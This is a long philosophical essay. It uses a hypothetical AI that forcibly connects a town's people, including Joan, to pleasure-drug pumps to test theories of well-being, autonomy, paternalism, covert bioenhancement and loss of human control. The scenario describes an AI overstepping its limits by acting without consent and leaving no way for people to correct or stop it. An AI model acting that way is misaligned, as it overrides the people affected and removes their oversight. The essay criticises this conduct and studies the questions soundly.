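According to *desire theories*, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Merely believing that she has it isn't enough. Joan wants to be with her daughter and wrongly believes that she is. She also wanted to keep driving her bus. The pump satisfies any desire she has to feel good, but it frustrates most of her other desires.

On the simplest desire theory, getting whatever you actually want is good for you. Silverstein's smokers show why few philosophers accept this. A more careful version counts only what people would want if they were well informed. But suppose Joan's neighbour Frank doesn't care about reality at all. He has only ever wanted to feel good, and would want the same if he knew everything. A desire theorist has to say that the pump is ideal for him. Bramble thinks most of us would feel that someone like Frank was still missing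 out, so the experience machine is a problem for desire theories as well as for hedonism. Nozick likewise thought that we want a connection to reality because it is important, and that our wanting it isn't what makes it important.

A desire theorist could accept that the pump is good for Frank, since what is good for people may vary as much as their tastes do. But the AI could make Joan more like Frank by removing her wish to see her daughter. The pump would then frustrate none of her desires, unless her earlier wishes still count.

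*Objective list theories* avoid this difficulty. They hold that certain things are good for people whether or not people want them, usually including knowledge, achievement and friendship, and often pleasure too. Joan lacks the first three. She doesn't know that the building next door caught fire, she no longer does the job in which she got several hundred people to work in a day, and she never speaks to her daughter, who lies two floors away. Frank lacks the same things, even if he has never cared about them.

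Defenders of the list have trouble explaining why these items belong on it and others don't. A professor may put knowledge near the top, while Joan might prefer a good garden. It also seems odd that something could be good for a person who doesn't enjoy it, like the success of Crisp's R, a novelist and scientist who took no pleasure in hers.

Kraut (2024), in a manuscript for the Tanner Lectures, doubts that knowledge, love and accomplishment are parts of a person's well-being. He would prefer to list intellectual exploration, feelings of loving and being loved, and a sense of accomplishment. These are experiences, and a person has few of them while asleep. Joan does badly on this list too, since she explores nothing and has no sense of accomplishment. But a good enough machine could presumably supply every item on it, including the feeling of being loved by people who don't exist. Someone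 who rejects Nozick's machine because life in it isn't real will also want the love to be real.

These ideas could be combined by saying that the greatest goods require both something worthwhile and the enjoyment of it. R had achievements without enjoying them, and Joan has enjoyment without achieving anything, so both miss out. This view seems more plausible than either hedonism or a bare list of goods, though it leaves open which things are worth enjoying.

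The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner stays closer to the hedonists. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that well-being is *authentic happiness*. By happiness he means being satisfied with one's life, which involves both judging that it is going well and feeling good. Happiness is authentic if it is informed and autonomous. It is informed if it doesn't depend on ignorance of something that would change the person's response, and autonomous if it reflects her own standards rather than ones she acquired through indoctrination or manipulation. Sumner thought the experience machine showed that a theory concerned only with how experiences feel is "too interior and solipsistic" (quoted in Silverstein).

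Sumner largely leaves it to the person herself whether being deceived makes her life worse. For example, a woman may never find out that her husband had an affair. If learning of it would have made her think her marriage was a sham, those years were worth less to her than she supposed, but not if she wouldn't have minded.

Joan's happiness fails both conditions. She is badly misinformed about her daughter, and she is satisfied because of the drug in her pump. She may not even be happy in Sumner's sense, since she hardly ever considers how her life is going.

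But the drug makes the first condition hard to apply. If somebody told Joan the truth while she was drugged, she would be delighted, because she is delighted by everything. We have to ask how she would respond if she were sober, and then we need a reason for preferring that response.

The second condition also has a problem, because outside influences shape everyone's standards. If a strict upbringing makes a person's contentment inauthentic, many ordinary lives are worse than they seem. Otherwise, we need to know why a drug is different. A two-year-old has no standards of her own, yet playing in a paddling pool is surely good for her.

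The theories also disagree about variations on Joan's story. Suppose she understood exactly what the pump would do, entered the building voluntarily, and knows where she is now. An informed-desire theorist could say that she got what she wanted. Sumner could say that her life is good, if choosing the drug freely makes the satisfaction it produces her own. On an objective-list theory, her life still has little good in it beyond pleasure and a little accurate knowledge of the pump.

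### Why the pump is worse than the machine

On each of these theories, Joan's life in the original story is worse than life in Nozick's tank. The person in the tank chose to be there, and comes out every two years to choose again. A desire theorist can say that the person in the tank got at least one thing they wanted, and Sumner can say that they made the decision with full information, even if they then forgot it.

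Someone on the experience machine may also have some of the goods on an objective list. Nozick concedes that a person could learn things from a temporary stay, and someone who worked through a mathematical proof on the machine would understand it. Nozick thinks she could make no free choices there. But Bramble points out that the machine could improve the options she seems to have and let her choose among them, so she would still exercise a kind of free will.

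Joan has no such choices. Even from the inside, her life contains little more than a memory of the rain, a vague idea of the seaside, and the feeling of being turned over. Nozick's experience machine would give her the experience of driving a bus, with traffic and rude passengers if she wanted them. Nozick says we want to feel things other than happiness, such as being profoundly moved by music or tragedy, but the pump changes Joan's drug mixture when her mood dips.

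The pump could be better than the machine in one respect, because a drug can change someone's mood without deceiving her. In the variation where Joan knows where she is and what is in her arm, she is in closer contact with reality than anyone in the machine. Buscicchi makes a similar point about an imaginary pill that raises people's mood without altering what they perceive. He says the pill makes their feelings no longer appropriate to their situation. Nozick wanted "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". On the pump, Joan could know that her daughter was seriously ill, understand what that meant, and still feel wonderful.

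### A poorer life and a miserable one

Almost everyone who rejects hedonism still thinks pleasure is good for people, so they have to weigh it against what Joan has lost. No objective list specifies how much pleasure would make up for the loss of a friendship. Nozick prefers a life that gets happier to one that gets less happy, even if the declining life contains slightly more happiness in total. But he adds that if the declining life contained vastly more, "the choice might be different". The pump gives Joan six times as much pleasure as before, and somebody who values her work and her daughter has to explain why that isn't enough to make up for what she has lost.

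It is even harder to explain why the pump would be bad for the hundred people in the town with chronic pain, whose days are worth −48 each. Some of them may be in too much pain to work or see their friends, so they would have less to lose than Joan. Nozick's argument doesn't cover them, since he set aside lives of torture. It seems reasonable to Buscicchi that someone with chronic pain or depression would want to plug in. An objective list theorist could agree, and could even think the pump better for some of the hundred than a free life that stayed as bad as it is now.

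A loss of well-being also doesn't show that the machines wronged Joan. People often make their own lives poorer, by drinking too much or staying in a dull job, usually without wronging anyone. And the machines could have wronged her while making her life richer. Suppose they had dragged her out of the bus depot, where she had spent two days hiding from them, and put her into a life with real friends, more knowledge and better work than she had ever had. She would be much better off on an objective list, but they would still have forced that life on her.

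## The case that drugging people without consent wrongs them

A friend who forged Joan's signature to accept the desk job would wrong her, even if she ended up happier than she ever was on the number 9 route. Her autonomy may matter as an ingredient of a good life, like friendship or knowledge, in which case she would lose some of it and get more of something else. Or it may give her a *claim* against other people, which requires them to leave certain decisions to her. If autonomy is only an ingredient, an AI might rightly drug one innocent person so that five others could go on running their lives. A claim rules that out, because it limits what anyone may do to a person, and only that person can waive it.

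Even a hedonist about well-being can rely on the claim, because it doesn't depend on the pump making Joan's life worse.

### What the drug takes away

Immanuel Kant, the German philosopher who made autonomy central to ethics, defined it as the capacity to govern oneself by reason. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a person who can step back from what she feels like doing, ask whether everyone could act on the same principle, and act on the answer. Joan does this if she wants to skip the last run on a wet night but drives it anyway because she couldn't accept every driver skipping theirs. On the pump, she never has to ask that question and probably couldn't follow it.

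Kant concluded that we must never treat people merely as means. Frischmann and Selinger, in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, accept this rule, though they think people created it, while Kant thought reason dictated it. The AI may break this rule even though it drugs Joan for the sake of her own pleasure. Kant argued that a false promise is wrong because the victim can't possibly agree to what the liar is doing to him, and Joan, hiding in the depot, hasn't been given anything to agree to. The AI would also replace her with a mind that felt more pleasure if it could, which suggests that it values her only as a place where pleasure happens.

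The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a different account in a 1971 paper. People have desires, and they also have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. One drug addict hates his craving and wants not to act on it, while another is glad of his. Frankfurt also describes a *wanton*, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on and who, in Frankfurt's view, isn't a person. Joan is probably a wanton by now, since she enjoys it when the machine turns her over but has no opinion about whether she should enjoy it.

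A more sophisticated drug might leave Joan able to reflect on her desires but make her approve of all of them. Frankfurt's account gives little reason to object to that drug, because it concerns how a person's desires fit together, regardless of where they came from.

Joseph Raz, an Israeli philosopher of law, took more account of a person's surroundings. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he calls an autonomous person part author of her own life. She needs the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. To illustrate the need for options, he describes a man trapped for life in a pit with enough food. Nobody is forcing him to do anything, but he can decide little more than when to eat and whether to scratch his left ear. Joan fails all three conditions while the drug works. If it wore off and the machines kept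 her in bed, she would be in much the same position as the man in the pit.

These accounts leave it unclear how long the wrong lasts. If Joan's claim depends on a capacity that the drug destroys, perhaps the machines stop wronging her once that capacity is gone. Frischmann and Selinger's discussion of slavery suggests an answer. They think slavery can take away a person's humanity, by which they mean her share in the ideals and capabilities that matter about being human. But she is still a human being, and they insist that she deserves respect whether or not she has that share, as a newborn baby does. On this view, the machines continue to wrong Joan every day that they fail to stop the pump.

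### Mill and the ruler who knows best

John Stuart Mill made the best-known argument against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill did allow others to argue or plead with him. Joan harms nobody by hiding in a bus depot, so the machines violate Mill's principle.

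But Mill was a utilitarian, and defended the principle by its good effects. His main argument was that a person usually knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than any official does, and cares more about them. When the public interferes in somebody's private life, it will therefore probably do so wrongly. This is a good argument against governments. It is a poor one against an AI that reads Joan's feelings from her scalp and has no goal except to improve them. (It does keep some force if hedonism is false, because the AI would then know what pleases her without knowing what is good for her.)

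Mill's other argument holds up better. He thought people develop judgement and character only by making choices, as they develop muscles only by using them. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, try court cases and even say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them. He wrote that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't the best in itself. If the AI makes Joan's choices for her, they are no longer hers, however much it knows. But Mill treats individuality as one of the elements of well-being, so a utilitarian has to weigh it against the others, including the great deal of pleasure the pump offers.

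The AI might also appeal to Mill's exceptions, but they don't cover Joan. Mill excluded children from his principle, and also whole peoples he called barbarians, for whom he thought despotism legitimate if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. A sufficiently capable AI might argue that we are all like children compared with it. But Mill's test was whether people can improve through free and equal discussion, and Joan can, however capable the AI is. Mill also expected even a despot to prepare people to govern themselves, and the pump makes them less able to do so.

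One of Mill's examples supports the machines' case slightly more. He says we may seize a man who is about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Perhaps Joan ran from the machines because she thought they would hurt her. Mill could then let them hold her long enough to explain what the pump does, but they would have to let her go once she understood.

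Mill also put a limit on consent. He thought the law should not let people sell themselves into slavery, because a man who does so gives up all later use of his liberty, and freedom can't require that he be "free not to be free". A lifetime on the pump ends a person's choices just as thoroughly. So Mill's argument seems to count against the pump even in the version of the story where Joan hears the truth and agrees to go in. At the least, it suggests that nobody should hold her to the agreement, and that the machines should wake her now and then and ask again.

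The American philosopher Joel Feinberg shared Mill's dislike of paternalism but did not accept this limit. He thought people would be entitled to choose slavery if the choice were fully voluntary, and that courts should refuse to enforce it mainly because they could so rarely be sure it was. An AI that could read Joan's mind might remove that doubt.

### Kind masters and happy slaves

Mill objects to interference, but the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit objects to the power to interfere, whether or not anyone uses it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person *dominates* another if he can interfere in her choices whenever he likes, without having to answer to her. A slave with a kind master may go for years without hearing an order, but her good treatment depends on his goodwill, so she has reason to keep him in a good mood. Pettit thinks she is unfree the whole time. On his view,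 a law can restrict people without dominating them, provided they control the lawmakers.

On Pettit's view, the trouble starts before any needle. If the machines could have taken Joan at any time, they dominated her while she was still driving the number 9. They would also dominate people who declined the pump in a version of the story where the AI respected refusals, because those people would keep their ordinary lives only as long as its goal allowed. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's critics, reply that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a master who will certainly never interfere takes little away. An AI with a fixed goal might be that predictable. But a predictable master still doesn't answer to anybody, and Joan could do nothing about it if the prediction turned out to be wrong. (Whether humanity as a whole keeps control over such a system is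 a further question.)

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Joshua Krook (2025) of the University of Antwerp imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. People let it choose their dinners, then their jobs and partners, because it chooses better than they do, and they gradually lose the skill of choosing. Eventually they can either decide for themselves and do worse, or submit to the AI. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over the decisions of someone who can't make them in her own interest. The comparison fails in a useful way, because a court appoints a guardian when somebody can't manage her affairs, not merely when someone else could manage them better.

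Krook claims that losing autonomy is a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate", and supports this with the example of the "happy slave". Defenders of slavery in the American South, such as George Fitzhugh and James Henry Hammond, said that enslaved people were happy and that food and shelter made up for their lost freedom. Northern visitors who heard them singing in the fields sometimes believed this claim. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, explained that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook adds that captives can develop feelings that aren't real, as in Stockholm syndrome, and concludes that people deprived of their freedom can't be truly happy.

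This is a strong reply to Fitzhugh, who had a motive to misread the singing. It doesn't work against the pump, because the story stipulates that Joan feels wonderful. Krook could say, as Sumner might, that her happiness isn't real, but he would then be using "happiness" to mean more than feeling good, and a hedonist will ask why the extra part matters.

He would do better to concede the happiness. Suppose one man enslaved in 1850 was content, and would have been less content as a free labourer in Ohio. His owner still had no right to own him. The case against slavery then doesn't depend on how anyone felt, and the case against the pump has to be independent of feelings too.

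It also helps with the idea that no reward can compensate. That idea is probably too strong if it is about well-being, since someone in constant agony might reasonably think relief worth more than running her own affairs. But if Joan has a claim to decide for herself, whether she is wronged doesn't depend on the size of the reward. A thief who takes a car and leaves twice its value in the parking space has still wronged the owner.

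### Enhancement without telling anyone

The nearest thing to a real debate about drugging a population is over *moral bioenhancement*, the use of drugs or other biological methods to make people morally better. No such drug could currently be used on a population. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that safe ones should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need them are least likely to want them (quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a 2014 review). They worry that technology will soon let one malicious person cause "ultimate harm", which would kill most people or make life not worth living.

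Parker Crutchfield, a philosopher at Western Michigan University's medical school, goes a step further. Crutchfield (2019), in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, argues that if enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought also to be secret. Doctors might give it to children along with their vaccines, without telling the parents, or a government might put it in the water. He assumes that it is safe, that it works, and that nothing else can prevent ultimate harm. He then compares a secret programme with an open one by the values that guide public health:

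- An open programme would let some people slip through, so it would be less likely to prevent the disaster.
- People who didn't want the drug would suffer from knowing that they had to take it.
- The state would have to fine, isolate or imprison those who refused, whereas nobody resists a programme they haven't heard of.
- Everyone would get the same treatment in secret, while in the open the rich could simply pay the fines.

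Crutchfield admits that an open programme does better on transparency, and perhaps on trust and solidarity, but thinks these matter less.

This reasoning has the strange implication that the machines should have put the drug in Joan's tea. That would have spared her two frightened days in the bus depot, and nobody would have had to chase her, but she would have lost her only chance to refuse. In *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, Austin-Eames (2023) makes this point against Crutchfield. If people know about a programme, they can decide whether refusing is worth the punishment, but they can't if it is secret. He thinks people who don't know that their liberty is restricted are only deluded about how much they have.

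Austin-Eames also doubts that the gains Crutchfield expects are large enough to justify deception. In the summer of 2021, about 3% of people in the UK refused a Covid vaccine. Disguising it as a flu jab would have reached them, but he thinks this small gain would hardly have justified deceiving them, especially given what might have happened if the public had found out. He doesn't conclude that enhancement should be open, because nobody knows how much danger people who refused enhancement would add.

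Crutchfield claims that secrecy is better for autonomy than openness. He thinks autonomy requires values that a person can embrace as her own. Someone who knows that a drug made her kinder may feel that the kindness isn't hers, but if she doesn't know, nothing stops her from embracing it. Zambrano (2019), in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, argues that autonomy is a reason to prefer an open programme. In one of his objections, an evil genius secretly gives people immoral desires. They would embrace those desires too, but that surely wouldn't make the desires their own.

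In *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, Crutchfield accepts that the evil genius's victims would have authentic desires. He says that all our mental states have outside causes, and that if this made them inauthentic, none of them would be ours. A display of watermelons at the front of a shop makes people want watermelon, and nobody thinks the display has violated their autonomy. Austin-Eames replies that the same reasoning would make a brainwashed person's beliefs authentic, and finds this implausible.

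Our claims against other people don't depend on knowing which desires are really ours, though the watermelon example shows that this is hard to say. Evolution wronged nobody by giving Joan many of her desires, just as a landslide wrongs nobody by killing a climber. We can still object when someone pushes a climber off a mountain or drugs people without their consent.

The shopper can also think about her budget and walk past the fruit, whereas a drug that alters her motives directly gives her nothing to think about. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, a 2021 paper, objects to biological enhancement even when people consent to it, because it bypasses their reasoning and makes them passive recipients. This seems too strict, since a depressed woman who reads about an antidepressant, asks her doctor and decides to try it has used her reasoning.

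Even if Crutchfield is right about moral enhancement, his argument does little to justify the pump. He compares enhancement to quarantine, which restricts people's autonomy to protect others. Mill could accept that, but Joan's ordinary life threatens nobody. Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, suggests that even moral enhancement might not have to be universal, because good behaviour might spread once enough people had taken the drug, much as vaccination can protect the unvaccinated. If we can sometimes let people refuse a drug meant to prevent a disaster, it is hard to see why the machines can't let Joan refuse one meant only to increase her own pleasure.

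Crutchfield argued in 2019 that if enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be covert. He said the argument "cuts both ways", since anyone who finds secret enhancement unacceptable can use it to reject compulsory enhancement. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, Crutchfield (2021) drops the condition and argues that enhancement should be both compulsory and covert.

### Lithium in the water

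Lithium is a closer comparison in one respect, because its purpose is to help the people who take it. Psychiatrists prescribe it to stabilise mood in bipolar disorder, and it appears to lower those patients' risk of suicide. It also occurs naturally in drinking water, and some researchers have found fewer suicides where the water contains more of it. *Lithium in Drinking Water as a Public Policy for Suicide Prevention* (Araya, Martínez and Barros, 2022) proposes discussing whether to add it.

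The amounts of lithium in drinking water are tiny. *Association Between Natural Lithium Exposure and Suicide Rate*, a 2025 study from Portugal, puts the usual maintenance dose for patients at roughly 170 to 340 milligrams of lithium a day. Danish tap water averages 11.6 micrograms a litre, so someone who drank two litres a day would take about twenty years to consume the smallest of these daily doses.

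Most of the evidence comes from comparing places. Araya and colleagues summarise an early study of 27 Texas counties, which found 8.7 suicides per 100,000 people a year where lithium was highest and 14.2 where it was lowest. The counties in the middle had 14.8, so any benefit appeared only at the highest levels. *History of Suicide Prevention with Lithium Treatment*, a 2025 review, counts 27 studies of the correlation, of which 13 found fewer suicides with more lithium, 8 found this only in part, and 6 found no link. Kawada (2022), in *Lithium in drinking water and suicide risk*, cites a pooled analysis in which higher lithium went with roughly half the odds of suicide among men, but warns that such data can't be used to infer any individual's risk. A county with more lithium may also have closer families or fewer guns, and comparing counties doesn't show whether the people who died drank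 more or less lithium than their neighbours.

Knudsen, Schullehner and colleagues (2017), in *Lithium in Drinking Water and Incidence of Suicide*, tried to avoid this problem by using Danish registers to follow 3.7 million individual adults for up to 22 years. They updated each person's exposure when they moved house and adjusted for age, sex, employment and whether they lived alone. There were 14,151 suicides, and they found no sign that lithium protected against them.

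That is the best single study here, but it doesn't settle the question. Knudsen and colleagues had to estimate each person's exposure from their municipality's average, and Danish water never exceeded 31 micrograms a litre, against 219 in parts of Texas. Lithium might still help at higher levels, but a study in Argentina, with levels up to 1,650 micrograms, found more suicides where lithium was higher. Only a trial that added lithium in some communities and not others could show what adding it does. Araya and colleagues call for such trials, with close monitoring for side effects.

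Suppose the trials succeeded, and lithium halved Denmark's 2012 suicide rate of 18.4 per 100,000. About eleven thousand people would have to drink it for a year to prevent one death. Nearly all of them would be taking a drug for a benefit they didn't need. Araya and colleagues suggest that communities should decide by democratic procedures. That would answer Pettit's objection, since voters could also decide to remove the lithium. It wouldn't satisfy Mill, because a majority can't consent on behalf of anyone who voted against it.

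Still, she could buy bottled water, and she would have the same job, opinions and plans the next morning. It would be strange to equate her position with Joan's, because Joan has no vote, bottled water or plans.

### Is autonomy only useful?

Silverstein explained our attachment to reality as a habit we formed because it usually makes us happier, and a hedonist can explain our attachment to autonomy in the same way. On this view, someone in the drugged world who still objects is acting on a habit that no longer makes them happier.

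Suppose two patients have the same successful operation. One agreed to it, but the other refused, and the surgeon anaesthetised her on a pretext and operated anyway. Most people would say that the surgeon wronged her, even if nobody, including her, ever found out. A hedonist can object that secret operations would make everyone afraid of hospitals, but that objection doesn't apply here, because an operation nobody discovers causes no fear or distrust.

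The hedonist can reply that our reaction to the surgeon's case has outlived its purpose. But this reply has the same weakness as Silverstein's argument, since our belief in the value of pleasure has a history too. Unless the hedonist can explain why only one of the two is out of date, the surgeon's case counts against the view that autonomy matters only because it is useful.

Another objection is that people readily give up autonomy. Soldiers and nuns promise obedience, and many drivers follow a satnav even when it is obviously wrong. Krook himself complains that we are too eager to trade liberty for convenience. If people give up autonomy for so little, the AI might seem to be offering Joan a very good trade by giving her so much pleasure in return for hers.

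An AI that drugs a woman without her consent takes her autonomy rather than buying it. People who join a convent exercise their autonomy by choosing to join, and most such bargains let them leave. Governments do sometimes force a sale, as when they take a house to build a railway and pay the owner its value. But they do it for the passengers' benefit, and no court would let them take a woman's house because she would be happier in a flat.

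This also answers the hedonist's appeal to the town's 192,000 points of pleasure a day. Joan's refusal doesn't deprive her neighbours of anything they badly need, because each person's share of the total comes from their own pump. If it did, we would have to weigh her claim against theirs. The AI could offer everybody a pump, connect those who said yes, and leave the rest alone. Many of the hundred people in chronic pain might accept at once. The only pleasure lost would be that of the people who refused.

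Children born in the drugged world are a harder case because a newborn can't give or refuse consent. Parents already make decisions for their children, and a hedonist could say that the AI is making a very generous one. Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which means that adults must keep certain choices available until the child is old enough to make them. Parents may choose their daughter's school, for example, but may not have her sterilised at the age of three, even if she would never miss having children. On this view, an AI that connects a baby to a drug pump and never disconnects it wrongs her, because it makes every later choice for her and prevents her from ever becoming able to consent.

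## The case that losing control is the central cost

Suppose everyone in Joan's town had heard the truth about the drug and agreed to take it, so the machines had wronged nobody. Three years later, the drug develops a fault that slowly dulls the pleasure, and the sensors don't detect it. Nobody in the town can do anything about it, because when they gave up their old lives they also gave up the means of getting them back. Some people think this loss of control is the worst feature of the drugged world, and that everyone's consent wouldn't make it any less bad.

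### Whose control, and over what

Joan controls her own life when she decides to go on driving a bus. A society governs itself when its members can change its laws and remove its rulers. Humanity can correct an AI when some people, somewhere, can stop it, replace it or change its goal. These kinds of control usually go together, but they can exist separately. If ten people looked after the pumps and had a working off switch, Joan would have no say in her own life, but people could still correct the AI. If the AI left alone everyone who declined the pump, those people could plan their own days and elect a mayor, but they couldn't change what the AI did next. People who put loss of control first are worried about losing self-government and the ability to correct the AI. Individual autonomy matters too, but the complaint about consent already covers it.

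Official definitions of loss of control focus on whether people can regain it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the evidence on AI risks, loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A footnote distinguishes active loss, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop deciding anything important. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar definition, "no clear path to regaining control", and adds that people could cause this deliberately by releasing a highly independent AI. So people could lose control even by voting unanimously for the pumps.

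Neither definition explains what control is, and Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that this omission is common. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, their paper, defines control as the ability to set goals one could plausibly attain and then reliably achieve them. They think this requires four things. People must be able to set new goals when the old ones fail. They need a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and acting. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The people and machines they rely on must also have goals that roughly agree with theirs. The drugged town has none of these. Joan forms no plans, never hears about the fire next door, and couldn't get out of bed to fight it.

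On this definition, people can be in control without controlling the AI. An AI that always helped people get what they set out to get would leave them in control, at least for now. But they would also need some way to make it help when they changed their minds, so the power to correct it still matters.

### Mistakes that nobody can mend

Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that babies hardly felt pain. Then researchers measured how badly the operations affected the babies, some parents found out and protested, and doctors changed their practice. People corrected this dreadful mistake because some of them could doubt it, collect evidence and change what doctors did.

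If hedonism is false, people in the drugged world will never discover this, and they couldn't act on the discovery if they did. This argument requires only that hedonism might be false, which even its defenders usually admit. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to establish the study of existential risk, argued in 2013 that since we may be badly confused about what is valuable, we should preserve and improve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it.

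The drugged world is also permanent, so we lose every better future as well as the present one. When Bostrom introduced the term *existential risk* in 2002, he included threats that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential as well as threats of extinction. In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He divides these into extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a form with little or no value.

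Ord also sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, according to an entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good. Only some people want the system in an enforced dystopia, such as *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while most people want it in a desired dystopia. The drugged world would change from enforced to desired as the machines drugged more of the population. The entry's example of a desired dystopia comes from Bostrom, who imagined people handing over so much to digital minds that a brilliant civilisation carried on with nobody conscious in it. Its members might insist that their lives were worth living, but they would be wrong because they would experience nothing.

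The argument from permanence supports the free world less than it seems to. If classical utilitarianism is true, a world in which everyone lived for ever like the luckiest people in today's richest countries could count as a dystopia, because it would have given up most of the pleasure possible. A world government that permanently banned the pump would then make the same kind of mistake as the machines. Permanence makes good outcomes better as well as bad ones worse, so it gives both sides a reason to avoid settling the matter while they might still be wrong.

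### A population that never complains

People usually find out that an arrangement is bad because somebody living under it objects. A landlord who lets a roof leak, for example, hears from the tenants. Nobody in the drugged world complains, but nobody would complain if things were going badly either. If Joan felt uneasy about her daughter, the pump would soon end the feeling. The AI would treat her doubt as a fault to correct in her, even though it might be the only sign that something was wrong with the system.

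This also makes the drugged world different from most tyrannies. A cruel king's subjects may keep quiet, but they know what they think, and they say it when he dies. Joan has no hidden opinion. She could object if the machines broke down and she woke with a clear head, but as long as they work, there is no opposition to discover.

The hedonist's reply that people who feel wonderful have nothing to complain about assumes that the drug works and that pleasure is all that matters. We would want complaints to help us check both assumptions, but people whom the drug has left unable to complain would be silent even if one of them were false.

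### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a government must decide whether to start drugging its population, and is weighing the outcomes over the next hundred years. It gives hedonism a probability of 0.6. As illustrative values, say that a century in the drugged world is worth 100 if hedonism is true and 10 if it is false, since pleasure is worth something on almost any view. A century in the free world is worth 60 either way.

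Drugging everybody now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10, or 64, while staying free permanently is worth 60. A government that had to make a permanent choice now should therefore drug everybody.

But suppose the AI can wait one year, and will then know whether hedonism is true. The year of waiting is worth 0.6, a hundredth of 60. If hedonism is true, the other ninety-nine years on the pumps are worth 99, for a total of 99.6. If hedonism is false, people stay free and the century is worth 60.

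| Choice | If hedonism is true (0.6) | If it is false (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug everyone now | 100 | 10 | 64 |
| Stay free for good | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait a year, learn the answer, then choose | 99.6 | 60 | 83.76 |

Waiting is worth nearly 20 points more than drugging everyone now, because it removes the 40 per cent chance of a century worth only 10. The British statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. If information is free and a person will respond to it rationally, getting it before she decides never lowers her expected value.

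Nobody is likely to find out within a year whether hedonism is true. Suppose the government waits, learns nothing and then starts the pumps anyway. It gets 0.6 for the first year and 0.99 × 64 for the rest, a total of 63.96, which is only 0.04 less than if it had started at once. Learning the answer would have been worth another 19.8. So waiting is better if the chance of learning the answer is more than 0.04 ÷ 19.8, or about one in five hundred.

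That looks like an easy test to pass, but it may not be. Philosophers have argued about hedonism since Plato, and if they have failed to settle it in about 2,400 years, the chance that they will do so in any particular year might be nearer one in 2,400. Waiting longer doesn't help much, because the chance needed rises too, to 2.2 per cent for a ten-year delay. The government's best reply is that it doesn't need certainty. It should leave people free if its confidence in hedonism falls below about 56 per cent, so a single good argument could change its decision. (It would gain less from the change, though. At a confidence of 0.5, freedom beats the pumps by only 60 to 55.)

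The calculation also assumes that a point of value means the same thing whether or not hedonism is true. A hedonist may reply that far more is at stake if it is true. Suppose the two worlds were worth 10,000 and 6,000 under hedonism, instead of 100 and 60, and the other numbers stayed the same. A year's delay would then lose more value than even a guaranteed answer could gain. This objection is hard to answer because there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value across moral theories.

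Waiting must also sacrifice little value. In the earlier figures for Joan's town, a free day held only an eighth as much pleasure as a drugged one, so a hedonist should really score the free world at 12.5. With that score, the chance of learning needed to justify a year's wait rises from 0.2 to about 1.6 per cent, which is still fairly low.

Waiting also helps only if people stay free in the meantime. While the government deliberates, another country might release an AI that takes over anyway, or a war might kill everybody. Suppose a year's wait has a one in ten chance of revealing the answer. A 3 per cent risk of extinction during that year would be enough to cancel the benefit of waiting, if starting the pumps would have prevented the extinction.

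None of this would persuade someone who is certain of hedonism. For her, drugging everybody now is worth 100 and waiting a year is worth 99.6. No discovery could change her mind, so waiting only loses her 0.4. Even if a year's delay were guaranteed to reveal whether hedonism is true, waiting wouldn't be worthwhile for anyone more than about 99.2 per cent confident in it.

But she could be certain that only pleasure matters and still doubt that the pumps produce it, because the designers might have measured pleasure badly. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the sensors track something else and the drugged world contains no pleasure. Drugging everyone now is then worth 90 to her, while waiting a year to find out is worth 95.64. She should wait if her chance of finding out is more than about 5 per cent. So unless a committed hedonist is also certain that the machines produce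 pleasure, she has another reason, besides the risk of a breakdown, to want people who can turn them off.

### Losing control without a pleasure objective

The machines in Joan's story took control because they had one goal and great power. People could also lose control without such an AI, and without anyone wanting it to happen. The EA Forum's entry uses an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which one rule requires everyone to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and another requires everyone to help kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but it survives because nobody can safely be the first to stop.

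Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think AI could produce something similar through ordinary competition. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. This need protects people more than votes and boycotts do, but we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumers do around 70 per cent of the spending. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because many strangers gain from growing, shipping and pouring it. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who might refuse an order.

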